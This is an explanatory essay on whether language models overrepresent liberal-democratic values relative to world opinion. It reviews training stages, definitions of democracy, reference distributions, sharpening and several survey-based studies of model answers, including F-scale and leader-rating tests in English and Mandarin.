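# Whether large language models overrepresent liberal-democratic values, and what authoritative sources and internet text have to do with it

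## How language models learn political answers, and what liberal-democratic values are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about politics. Their replies often resemble what an educated person in a Western democracy would say, for example that elections should be free and courts independent. Some researchers conclude that the models overrepresent liberal-democratic values, meaning that they express support for free elections, civil liberties, a free press, equal rights and legal limits on power more often, or more firmly, than the world's people do. The usual explanation is that much of the text the models learn from was written by Western institutions and by the fairly narrow group of people who write on the internet. Both the claim and the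 explanation are open to dispute.

### Four places where an answer takes shape

Take the question "Should a country have a free press?" Four separate things can shape a chatbot's reply, and they act at different times.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The main collection for OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data, is about four terabytes, according to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable, by lowering the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. If most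 documents that contain the words "a free press is" continue with "essential to democracy", and only a few with "a weapon of foreign powers", the model will come to favor the first ending, even though nobody marks political answers right or wrong at this stage.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has no settled opinion about the press and continues whatever text it is given. Given the opening lines of an editorial in a ruling party's newspaper, it will write more of the editorial, but it may follow a bare question about the press with a list of further exam questions. This makes base models difficult to survey, and Ceron and colleagues got less consistent answers from them than from models with further training.

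This further training, called post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. It uses much less text. For OLMo 3, it took about three gigabytes of example dialogues, then under one gigabyte of paired answers. On the dialogues, the model still predicts the next token, but the text is now a helpful reply to a request. In each pair of answers, a person or another program has marked one as better, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. If the markers regularly prefer a reply that explains why press freedom matters and then mentions libel law and state secrets, the assistant will become more likely to reply that way, even if the base model could have written many other replies.

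Some developers also write down the principles they want the assistant to follow. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a long document of these principles. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith name "elections, courts, free press, institutional oversight" as checks that make power accountable, and they treat the persecution of journalists as a sign of illegitimate power. But they also want Claude to be even-handed on political topics, to avoid unsolicited opinions, and to present several perspectives where there is no moral or empirical consensus. A model trained on both passages could plausibly answer the press question with a plain yes or with a survey of views.

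A company that deploys a model can place hidden instructions, often called a system message, before the user's text. These instructions change the text the model is continuing but not its weights. A bank might tell its chatbot to decline political questions, and a ministry of information might tell its chatbot to describe the national press law favorably. Askell and Carlsmith allow businesses that build on Claude to change its political defaults, within limits. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but businesses that build chatbots on its models write their own instructions.

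The last influence is web search, for chatbots that have it. The chatbot turns the question into a query, fetches pages and adds their text to the conversation before it answers. A query in English may bring up press-freedom organizations and encyclopedia articles, while the same query in another language may bring up a government portal. The model then continues from that text, much as the base model continued from the party newspaper.

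The probability that a model gives a particular answer can be written as P_θ(answer | instructions, pages, question). Pretraining and post-training set the weights θ. The instructions and retrieved pages are inputs, which can differ between two products, two countries or two days. This distinction matters when looking for the source of a skew, which is a consistent difference between a model's answers and some stated standard. A researcher who queries a model directly, with no system message and no search, measures the effect of training alone. Someone who types the question into a consumer app sees the combined effect of all four and cannot tell from the reply which one caused a skew.

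### What counts as a liberal-democratic value

The American political scientist Robert Dahl spent decades on the question of what a country needs before it can reasonably be called democratic. Dahl (2015), in *On Democracy*, arrives at six institutions:

1. Elected officials control government decisions about policy.
2. Citizens choose those officials in free, fair and frequent elections.
3. Citizens may express themselves on political matters, and criticize the government and the prevailing ideology, without danger of severe punishment.
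4. Citizens have access to alternative sources of information.
5. Citizens may form independent associations, including political parties and interest groups.
6. Every adult who lives permanently in the country and is subject to its laws has these rights.

Dahl calls a system with all six a polyarchy, from the Greek for "rule by the many". He uses a separate word because actual countries always fall short of the democratic ideal, and because a small club or committee could be democratic without, say, political parties. He considers three ways of drawing up the list: studying what reformers historically demanded and got, looking at the countries people ordinarily call democracies, and imagining what a large country would need. He thinks all three lead to the same six.

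The free press falls under the fourth item. Dahl requires that citizens have a right to seek out independent sources of information, such as newspapers, that these sources actually exist outside the control of the government or any other single political group, and that the law protect them effectively. A country whose constitution guarantees press freedom would still fail if one party owned every newspaper. In a 1971 table, Dahl had already listed alternative sources of information among the things people need to form political preferences, before they express any at the polls.

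The six institutions don't include courts and legislatures that can restrain an elected government, which most people would consider part of *liberal* democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, includes these restraints in its liberal democracy index, which rates countries from 0 to 1 and draws on the judgments of more than 4,000 country experts. The definition in Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026) is about protecting individuals and minorities against both the state and the majority. Under this negative view of political power, a democracy is judged "by the limits placed on government".

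The index has two main parts, electoral and liberal, and the V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) lists every indicator in each. The electoral part follows Dahl closely. Six of its eight indicators for expression and information concern the media, including censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship and the range of perspectives in print and broadcasting. The liberal part adds equality before the law, personal liberties such as freedom from torture and freedom of religion, and the power of judges and legislators to hold the executive to account.

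Dahl and V-Dem describe countries, but the same institutions can be used to classify a chatbot's replies. A reply expresses a liberal-democratic value when it supports one of these institutions or objects to its removal. *Artificial Authority* (Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik, 2025) reviews survey questions that measure people's support for them. The Pew Research Center, for example, has asked respondents in 34 countries how important it is to have honest elections, impartial courts, media free from censorship and freedom for opposition parties. People typically endorse fair courts more strongly than a free press or the rights of the opposition, so the size of any gap between a model and the public will depend on which institutions a test asks about.

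### A left-right lean and self-expression values

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the different meanings of "liberal". In American usage, it means left of center. Ceron and colleagues use "liberal economic policy" to mean free markets, which the models they tested tended to oppose, and "liberal society" to mean permissive social policy, which the models tended to favor. V-Dem uses "liberal" to mean limits on government.

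A left-right lean is a preference between the parties or policies that compete inside a democracy. Agreeing that "Childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week" expresses such a lean. Ceron and colleagues took a very similar statement from a voting advice application, a website that matches voters with parties, and classed agreement as support for a larger welfare state. Agreement doesn't show whether someone wants free elections. East Germany had extensive, cheap public childcare without free elections, and many committed democrats would rather leave childcare to families. The V-Dem Institute counts universal welfare programs, and equality in health and education, toward an egalitarian index separate from its measure of liberal democracy, so a low-tax democracy can score as well on liberal democracy as a high-tax one.

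Self-expression values are harder to separate from liberal-democratic ones. Survey researchers use the term for a cluster of secular, individualist attitudes that put personal choice ahead of religious authority, family expectations and conformity. One example is "Divorce can be justified", a moral judgment that voters on the left and right can share and that is not about who should govern or how. The Soviet Union made divorce very easy in the 1920s while it banned every party but one. Still, the two sets of values overlap, partly because societies where people hold such attitudes also tend to be democracies, and partly because of how the questionnaires are written, since some standard questions about self-expression measure how highly people rank free speech as a national goal.

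Unlike these, "Newspapers should be free to publish criticism of the government" expresses only a liberal-democratic value. A socialist, a free-market conservative and a devout person who thinks divorce is a sin can all agree with it.

Tests of language models often blur these distinctions. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik measure democratic and autocratic attitudes partly with the Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale, a set of statements that psychologists use to detect submission to authority, hostility to outsiders and attachment to tradition. One statement is that gays and lesbians are as healthy and moral as anybody else. A model that agrees gets a less authoritarian score, although the statement is about sexual morality, not political institutions. Another is a wish for a mighty leader who will destroy the "radical new ways and sinfulness" ruining the country, and a model might reject it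 because of the leader, the reference to sinfulness or both. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik also describe a World Values Survey item that isolates political attitudes much better, because it asks about having a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections and doesn't mention sin.

### The overrepresentation argument

With the terms fixed, the case for overrepresentation comes down to four premises:

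1. A model's political answers follow the text on which it trained.
2. That text comes mostly from Western institutions and from a narrow set of internet writers.
3. Those institutions and writers hold liberal-democratic values more than humanity as a whole does.
4. Later training does not undo the effect.

If all four hold, a model's answers will be more liberal-democratic than the opinions of the world's people.

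The best direct evidence that models' political answers follow their training text comes from Ceron and colleagues. They put 239 policy statements to several open models, asking each statement in 72 versions and 30 times per version, for 2,160 answers per statement. They then sampled the training data and scored the documents on the same eight policy issues as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the models' scores and the documents' scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is high, but each correlation rests on only eight points, and a correlation cannot show that different text would have produced different answers. The issues were topics such as migration, welfare and the environment, so the study is evidence about a left-right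 lean, and support for courts and elections would need a separate test.

A model can follow its training text in more than one way. Suppose 60 percent of documents about the press favored its freedom, the same share as among the world's adults. A model that matched its text would favor press freedom in 60 percent of its replies, while one that always gave the most common answer would favor it in all of them. This tendency toward the most common answer, known as sharpening, could make models overrepresent liberal-democratic values for reasons unrelated to Western writers, even if the training text perfectly reflected the world's opinions.

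Researchers widely support the premise about who wrote the training text. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik connect it with WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. But the premise groups sources that check what they publish, such as encyclopedias and statistics offices, with forums, which do not. These two kinds of sources might influence a model's answers in different directions, and a developer who wanted to change the mix would have to know which one was influencing the answers.

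The comparison with humanity has to rest on opinion surveys, because counts of regimes describe governments rather than people's values. V-Dem's latest annual report, as summarized in SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026), finds that autocracies governed almost three in four of the world's people at the end of 2025. But people who live under censorship may want a free press very much.

Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, so post-training did not undo the lean. The example dialogues used in later training contained about six left-leaning political documents for each right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in the pretraining text. OLMo 3 was the only model they could follow through every stage of training. If developers train an assistant on principles that name a free press among the checks on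 power, post-training may add liberal-democratic values as well as preserve them. The answers would then be skewed as the argument predicts, but the internet would not be the only cause, and perhaps not the main one.

The main reply to these arguments is that factual knowledge is not ideological. Whether a government jails reporters or an election was rigged does not depend on who wrote it down. A model that has learned such facts from reliable sources may sound liberal-democratic simply because it is well informed, in which case its distance from average world opinion would not be a sign of bias.

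## Overrepresented compared with whom

Suppose a chatbot favors a free press in 95 percent of its replies. This is overrepresentation only if the chatbot should have matched some lower share. The spread of opinion that supplies that share is called the reference distribution. People who disagree about whether models are skewed have often just picked different reference distributions.

### Five things to compare a model with

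The most common comparison group is the world's adults, and the premise that Western writers are more liberal-democratic than humanity as a whole depends on that choice. But no survey reaches every country, and most studies compare models with national averages. Averaging these across countries gives Iceland as much weight as India. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten models with people across Europe and omits population weights so that the largest countries don't drive the results. That makes sense for a question about countries, but weighting by population could give a different result.

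A company might care more about the people who use its product. Different products have different users, and a product's user base changes as it spreads, so a model can become more or less skewed relative to its users even if its weights stay the same.

The natural way to judge what training did to a model is to compare it with the people who wrote its training text. Those people are not typical of the world's population. More than 93 percent of the training text of GPT-3, announced by OpenAI in 2020, was in English, according to *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites figures from around the same time that put internet use at 98 percent in Northern Europe and 29 percent in Africa. Internet text doesn't represent its users equally either, since someone who posts every day is counted hundreds of times and someone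 who only reads isn't counted at all.

When a question has a factual answer, relevant experts are a better reference than the general public. Few people would want a chatbot's view of vaccine safety to match average world opinion. Political scientists can help answer whether independent courts reduce corruption, which is partly a factual question, but they have no special authority on whether people *ought* to have a free press.

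The last candidate is a normative standard, such as human rights law, rather than a distribution of opinion. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia scored five models on how closely their answers matched those of WEIRD countries and, separately, on whether the answers conflicted with human rights principles. A model can meet a normative standard even if its answers are far from world opinion.

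### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot says in 95 percent of its replies that newspapers should be free to criticize the government. Suppose also that 55 percent of the world's adults support this position, along with 70 percent of the chatbot's users, 75 percent of the documents in its training text that discuss the matter, and 90 percent of legal scholars. Finally, suppose that human rights law requires this freedom.

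| Reference | Share in favor | Skew of the model |
|---|---|---|
| World's adults | 55% | +40 points |
| Users | 70% | +25 points |
| Training text | 75% | +20 points |
| Legal scholars | 90% | +5 points |
| Human rights law | 100% (required) | −5 points |

So the same chatbot overrepresents the position by 40 points or underrepresents it by 5.

The 40-point skew against the world has two parts:

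95 − 55 = (75 − 55) + (95 − 75) = 20 + 20

The first 20 points come from the mix of text, where the position has more support than it does in the world. The other 20 come from sharpening, assuming that post-training hasn't pushed the model toward this position. One can check that assumption by asking the model about a liberal position that only 25 percent of the text supports. Sharpening exaggerates whichever side is ahead, so it should lower support to about 5 percent, whereas a push toward liberal positions would raise it.

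The equal split is a little misleading, though, because the two causes interact. A simple model of sharpening raises the odds of an answer to some power k:

p′/(1 − p′) = (p/(1 − p))^k

In the example, training text at 75 percent has odds of 3 to 1, and replies at 95 percent have odds of 19 to 1, so k is about 2.7. If the developer rebalanced the text to match the world's 55 percent and left the sharpening alone, the model would favor the position in about 63 percent of replies, and the skew would shrink from 40 points to 8. Removing the sharpening instead would leave a skew of 20 points. Rebalancing reduces the skew more here because sharpening had been magnifying the text's imbalance. But with extreme sharpening, where the model always gives the majority answer, rebalancing to 55 percent would have no effect.

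### The first comparisons with world opinion

Real models do sharpen, sometimes dramatically. The early evidence comes from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic. They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with answers from people in many countries. The set has 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that has surveyed national samples about politics, religion and family since the 1980s.

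For each question, they recorded the probability that one of Anthropic's models gave to each option and compared it with the share of people in each country who chose that option. Their measure of similarity was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, that distance is

√(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. The invented chatbot above would have a similarity of 0.59 with the world, 0.71 with its users and 0.75 with its text. Low similarity can't show whether a model is too liberal or not liberal enough, because the measure doesn't include the direction of the difference. Sharpening can also lower a model's similarity with everyone.

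Averaged over all the questions, the model was most similar to people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. But on one question, about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35 percent. Forty-one percent of Americans chose the economy, as did 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians. The model was thus 82 points below Russians but also 40 points below Americans, so its answer was not typical of Americans either, even though its opinions resembled theirs overall.

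Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved toward that country's, but some moved much too far. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42 percent found it acceptable. Asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent and "acceptable" 0.5 percent, a stereotype that hid the division among Russians. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

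In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations, using questions from the World Values Survey. They drew 1,000 GPT responses to each question, roughly the size of a national sample. GPT fell closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with suitable data, GPT's answers resembled a nation's average answers less as that nation's cultural distance from the United States grew (r = −0.70). When the questions were analyzed in separate groups, GPT was particularly close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes. In some respects, its pattern of answers was unlike any country's.

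The best-known picture of the subject comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which uses the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map turns answers to ten survey questions into a position on two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities and the qualities that children should learn. Each axis is a weighted sum of the answers, and a statistical procedure sets the weights to best separate the countries.

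Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's nearest neighbor was Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and its farthest was Jordan, at 4.10. The models had been instructed to respond as "an average human being". A model that represented the average human accurately would have landed somewhere near the middle of the map, not close to Finland, whatever its own leanings.

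Telling the newer models which country the imaginary respondent came from reduced the distance for 71 to 81 percent of countries. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan shrank from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland, which it had matched closely without the instruction, grew from 0.20 to 2.43.

Only two of the ten questions behind this map bear on liberal democracy. One is about signing petitions, which is a form of political participation, and the other lets people rank free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices. The other eight cover topics such as religion, sexuality, trust and upbringing. The map is therefore good evidence that the GPT models had unusual self-expression values, but only weak evidence about their positions on elections or courts.

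### Wealth, more than the West

"WEIRD" combines five properties that tend to occur together, so a resemblance to WEIRD countries could reflect any of them. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) separated them. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, 47 questions on social values from the World Values Survey and measured how far its answers were from those of people in 64 countries and territories. They then used a regression to estimate how that distance varied with whether a country was Western and with its average years of schooling, industrial performance, income per person and political rights.

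Only two of the five factors made a statistically clear difference once the others were held constant. The model's answers were closer to those of countries with higher incomes (standardized coefficient −0.47) and of Western countries (−0.32). Political rights had no reliable additional effect. East Asia and Russia were relatively well represented, which a simple contrast between the West and the rest would not predict.

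The gap between the two coefficients should be read cautiously, because income is a fine-grained number, "Western" is a yes or no, and the evidence for the Western effect only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the result fits Atari and colleagues' finding that GPT's resemblance to a country correlated more strongly with the country's income per person (0.85) than with its cultural distance from the United States. It also suggests a different remedy, because a developer who added Japanese and Korean text to reduce Western bias would still leave out most of the people missing from the data.

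Qi and colleagues also found that a country's rating for internet freedom accounted for part of the effects of wealth and of being Western, while the percentage of its people online did not. This is consistent with censorship keeping some opinions out of the training text, though a national rating is a very indirect measure of what that text contains. They chose an old model because newer ones such as GPT-4 tended to put extreme probabilities on single options, and this sharpening made their answers hard to compare with the spread of human answers.

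### Do newer models still look Western?

Later tests have mostly still found that language models' answers are closest to those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), Atari says his team repeated its analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and the results hardly changed. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data and also found the closest match for WEIRD countries.

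Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping exercise with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, including every Chinese one. But the exact positions were unstable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, more than the distance between many countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality changed in 25 of 29 rewordings.

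To measure this instability, Nguyen and Ahmad divided the variation in each model's answers to a question by the variation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 42 percent of cases, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences the test was supposed to detect. This is a serious problem for claims that one model's values resemble Finland's and another's resemble the Netherlands'. It matters less for the claim that models share a lean, because such noise is unlikely to have made all ten lean the same way. Asking every question in English could have done so.

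Their results also show how sharpening distorts the map. Four of the models always rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10. A country's average is 10 only if every respondent answers 10, so even a model that agreed with the majority in the most permissive country would score above that country's average.

The European comparison is the most detailed look at current models, and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Wightman and colleagues asked each model 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and compared its most common answer to each question with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. A person's score for agreement with a model is 1 when all the answers match, and falls as the answers get further apart. On average, the models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians, a gap of 0.09. They also agreed more with people who were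 richer, better educated, less religious and more interested in politics. The gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.04 between people living comfortably and people in serious financial difficulty.

These gaps are modest and can't be compared directly with distances on the map, but they show that "Western" is too coarse a description, because a poor, devout Bulgarian and a rich, secular Swede are both European. People who spent the most time online agreed with the models more than average, as one might expect if they had written more of the training text, but puzzlingly, so did people who spent little or no time online.

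High agreement with a group of people doesn't always mean that a model shares their views. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.75, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The models also differed greatly in how consistently they answered. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 percent of the questions it answered, a level of unanimity that no survey of real people would produce. GPT-5.5 did so on 54 percent and DeepSeek V4 on 15 percent.

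### How much of the world supports democracy?

So far, the comparisons have been mainly about values in general. The overrepresentation argument needs something narrower, a gap in *liberal-democratic* values.

In Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024), majorities in all 24 countries surveyed said that rule by elected representatives would be a good way to govern. Median support across the countries was 77 percent, compared with 26 percent for a strong leader who can decide without interference from parliament or the courts and 15 percent for military rule. A model that always endorsed representative democracy would therefore agree with the majority in every country surveyed. The 23-point gap between the model and the median country would be largely sharpening, meaning exaggeration of a view that most people already hold.

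Two-thirds of Indians and about half of Indonesians told Pew Research Center that an unchecked leader would be a good thing, and Mexicans and Kenyans were roughly evenly split. Pew's median counts all 24 countries equally, regardless of population, and they did not include China, Russia or any Arab state. The World Values Survey covers more autocracies and shows higher overall support for unchecked leaders. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world*, which credits *The Economist*, reports that more than two-fifths of respondents in the latest round favored such a leader. Nearly a quarter approved of army rule, although only about a tenth called democracy a bad thing.

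Some people evidently support both democracy and rule by a strongman. Pew Research Center's *Liberal Democracy's Crisis of Confidence* (2018) describes support for democratic rights as widespread but often tepid. A model's answers may therefore differ from the public's less in whether they favor democracy than in how firmly they favor it, and in whether they treat an unchecked leader as incompatible with it.

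Decent evidence suggests that the people who write more of the internet's text also support limits on power more firmly. In 15 of the 24 countries, people with less education were more likely than others to approve of a strong leader, and in 16 they were more accepting of military rule. Income showed a similar pattern in fewer countries. Since wealth and education make people more likely to write online, the premise about who holds liberal-democratic values looks right for limits on power. It is true for elections only in a weak sense, because nearly everyone wants them.

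Sharpening alone can't explain the distance between models and world opinion on religion, family and sexuality. Sharpening would only exaggerate whatever most of the world thinks, but a model that rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 is at the opposite end of the scale from most people in Jordan or Nigeria. A model could be close to world opinion on elections and very far from it on divorce, so a single score that averages the two would not accurately describe either.

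### What people mean by "democracy"

The 77 percent who endorse representative democracy may not all mean the same thing by it. *Democracy Misunderstood* (Welzel and Kirsch, 2017) analyzes World Values Survey data from 2010 to 2014, in which about 75,000 people in 60 countries rated how essential possible features of democracy were, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Possible feature of democracy | Rated 8 or higher | Rated 1 ("not at all") |
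|---|---|---|
| People choose their leaders in free elections | 67% | 3% |
| Women have the same rights as men | 65% | 4% |
| Civil rights protect people from state oppression | 56% | 4% |
| People obey their rulers | 37% | 12% |
| The army takes over when government is incompetent | 21% | 28% |
| Religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws | 18% | 28% |

Many people who rate free elections highly do not reject army takeovers. More than a fifth of respondents scored high on both the three liberal features and the three authoritarian ones, and the correlation between the two sets was close to zero overall. By country, it ranged from −0.41 in Japan, where people tended to see the two sets as contradictory, to +0.45 in India, where people who favored one set tended to favor the other. On a 0-to-1 index of the authoritarian features, Germany and Sweden averaged 0.16, and Egypt and Pakistan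 averaged 0.85.

Welzel and Kirsch call the authoritarian answers misunderstandings, which is partly a judgment about who gets to define "democracy". Some answers may also be less authoritarian than they look. A person who thinks that obeying rulers is essential to democracy might just mean that people should obey laws made by an elected parliament. The idea that the army should remove an incompetent government is harder to interpret as liberal.

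A chatbot that always gives free elections a 10 and army takeovers a 1 would have a fairly ordinary view of elections, which 67 percent of respondents rated at least an 8. But only 28 percent rejected army takeovers as completely. The chatbot would be applying one consistent view of democracy, yet its skew would be small on the first question and large on the second. Asking models or people whether they support "democracy" hides this difference, so it is better to ask about specific institutions.

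### When people are afraid to answer

All of this assumes that survey answers are sincere, but people in an autocracy may give the answer they think is safe. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They show one group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for the government. Each person says only *how many* statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.2, about 70 percent of people must agree with the sensitive statement, yet nobody has revealed an individual opinion. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* describes four such experiments in an online survey in China. Support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than in the list experiments.

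Fear may be less common elsewhere. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) reports that people in many authoritarian systems skip questions about their government no more often than people in democracies do, although self-censorship was higher where nobody could compete for the top office in an election. Welzel and Kirsch found no link between state repression and missing answers, and argue that authoritarian ideas of democracy are sincere. But skipping a question may itself look suspicious, so someone who is frightened enough might answer and lie instead. The list experiments are more convincing on this point, but they concern support for a particular government, and a person can fear criticizing the president without fearing an abstract question about armies and elections.

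If people do hide liberal opinions, surveys understate the world's support for liberal-democratic values and overstate the models' skew. In the invented example, suppose people in countries with a third of the world's adults understated their support for a free press by 20 points. True support worldwide would then be about 62 percent instead of 55, and the model's skew would fall from 40 points to 33. But fear can also inflate support for democracy in surveys. Many autocracies, including China, officially call themselves democracies, so praising democracy is the safe answer there too, and some of the support for it in surveys may reflect caution.

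## Democratic and authoritarian government in model answers

Most of the questions that placed GPT-4o near Finland were not about government, but other researchers have asked models about government directly. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers gave eight models from American, Chinese and French companies three tasks, in English and then in Mandarin. The models rated statements about authority, rated the leaders of 197 states, and named role models for 222 nationalities.

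### Statements about authority

The first task used the F-scale ("F" for fascism), which the philosopher Theodor Adorno and three psychologists published in 1950 to measure how receptive a person might be to fascist ideas. It has 30 statements, such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." The models answered each one on a scale from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 6 ("agree strongly"). Each model's score is the average of its answers, and the midpoint of the scale is 3.5.

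In English, all eight models scored below the midpoint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest (1.89), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.03). Every model scored higher in Mandarin, and Llama 4 Maverick rose above the midpoint. The increase was statistically clear for four models (Claude, GPT-4o, Llama and Ministral). For the second task, the table gives the difference between each model's average rating of democratic leaders and its average rating of authoritarian ones.

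| Model | F-scale, English | F-scale, Mandarin | Leader gap, English | Leader gap, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.89 | 2.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.03 | 2.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.04 | 2.98 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 2.83 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.59 | 3.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.65 | 2.90 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 2.73 | 2.88 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
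| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.79 | 3.86 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Like the Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale, the F-scale is an imprecise measure here, because many of its statements have little to do with government. One is that there will always be war and conflict, and another compares modern sex lives with those of the Greeks and Romans. Agreement also counts as authoritarian on every statement, so a model that agrees slightly more readily with any statement in Mandarin will look more authoritarian in that language.

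Two of the published examples suggest that this matters. Llama's agreement that insults to honor deserve punishment rose from 1.33 in English to 3.00 in Mandarin. But another statement, that the country needs devoted leaders more than it needs laws and political programs, is much closer to a question about institutions. Llama scored 4.00 on it in both languages, and Claude scored slightly lower in Mandarin than in English.

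The scale also lacks a neutral answer, so a model has to take a side. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether this mattered by offering three of the models a seventh, middle option, and the scores didn't change significantly. Comparing the scores with people's is harder. The paper cites a human average of about 3.84, but that figure describes Americans around 1950. Adorno's team also converted answers to a scale from 1 to 7, so the average was just below their midpoint, not above it. The models clearly reject most of these statements, but that alone can't establish that they reject them more than people do today.

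### Ratings of 197 leaders

For the second task, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted 39 questions from opinion polls in the United States and Europe. The questions cover approval of a leader in general and on particular policies, the leader's character, the emotions the leader evokes and the country's prospects. They left out questions that openly favor one kind of regime, such as those on civil rights, to test whether a preference would appear without such a cue. Each question had four possible answers, again with no middle option. They averaged the answers and rescaled the result to run from −1 (unfavorable) to +1 (favorable). They used V-Dem's classification of regimes to sort the leaders into democratic and authoritarian.

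In English, every model rated democratic leaders higher on average than authoritarian ones, by between 0.14 and 0.24. These gaps are small. Moving one answer up by one option raises a leader's score by about 0.017, so a gap of 0.15 amounts to the typical democratic leader scoring one option higher on about nine of the 39 questions.

There were many exceptions. The five leaders Gemini rated highest in English included Narendra Modi of India, Mohammed bin Zayed of the United Arab Emirates and Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine. All three count as authoritarian here because V-Dem classified their countries as autocracies. Ukraine had suspended elections under martial law, but few people would see admiration for Zelenskyy as sympathy with autocracy. Moving him to the democratic group would slightly widen the gap for models that rate him highly.

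The gap narrowed in Mandarin for six of the eight models, and the change was statistically clear for five of them. It widened slightly for Gemini and Grok. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, and six also rated democratic leaders higher, so the narrowing mostly did not come from lower ratings of democratic leaders. Ministral's average for authoritarian leaders rose from −0.21 in English to +0.28 in Mandarin, well above its English average for democratic leaders. The models seem to be more approving in Mandarin generally, which would also raise their F-scale scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because authoritarian leaders' ratings rose more than democratic leaders' in most models. State-coordinated media in the Chinese training text could account for the rest.

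To limit costs, the researchers asked each model each question about each leader only once. Averaging over dozens of leaders can reduce the resulting noise, but any single leader's score is less reliable. Claude and Grok also declined to answer so often that the researchers advise giving these two models' ratings less weight.

### Role models

In the third task, models answered questions that didn't mention politics, such as "Who are some Cuban role models?" Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each person named as a political figure or not, and each political figure as democratic or authoritarian. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 100 and found the classifications plausible, and those of three other models largely matched Gemini's.

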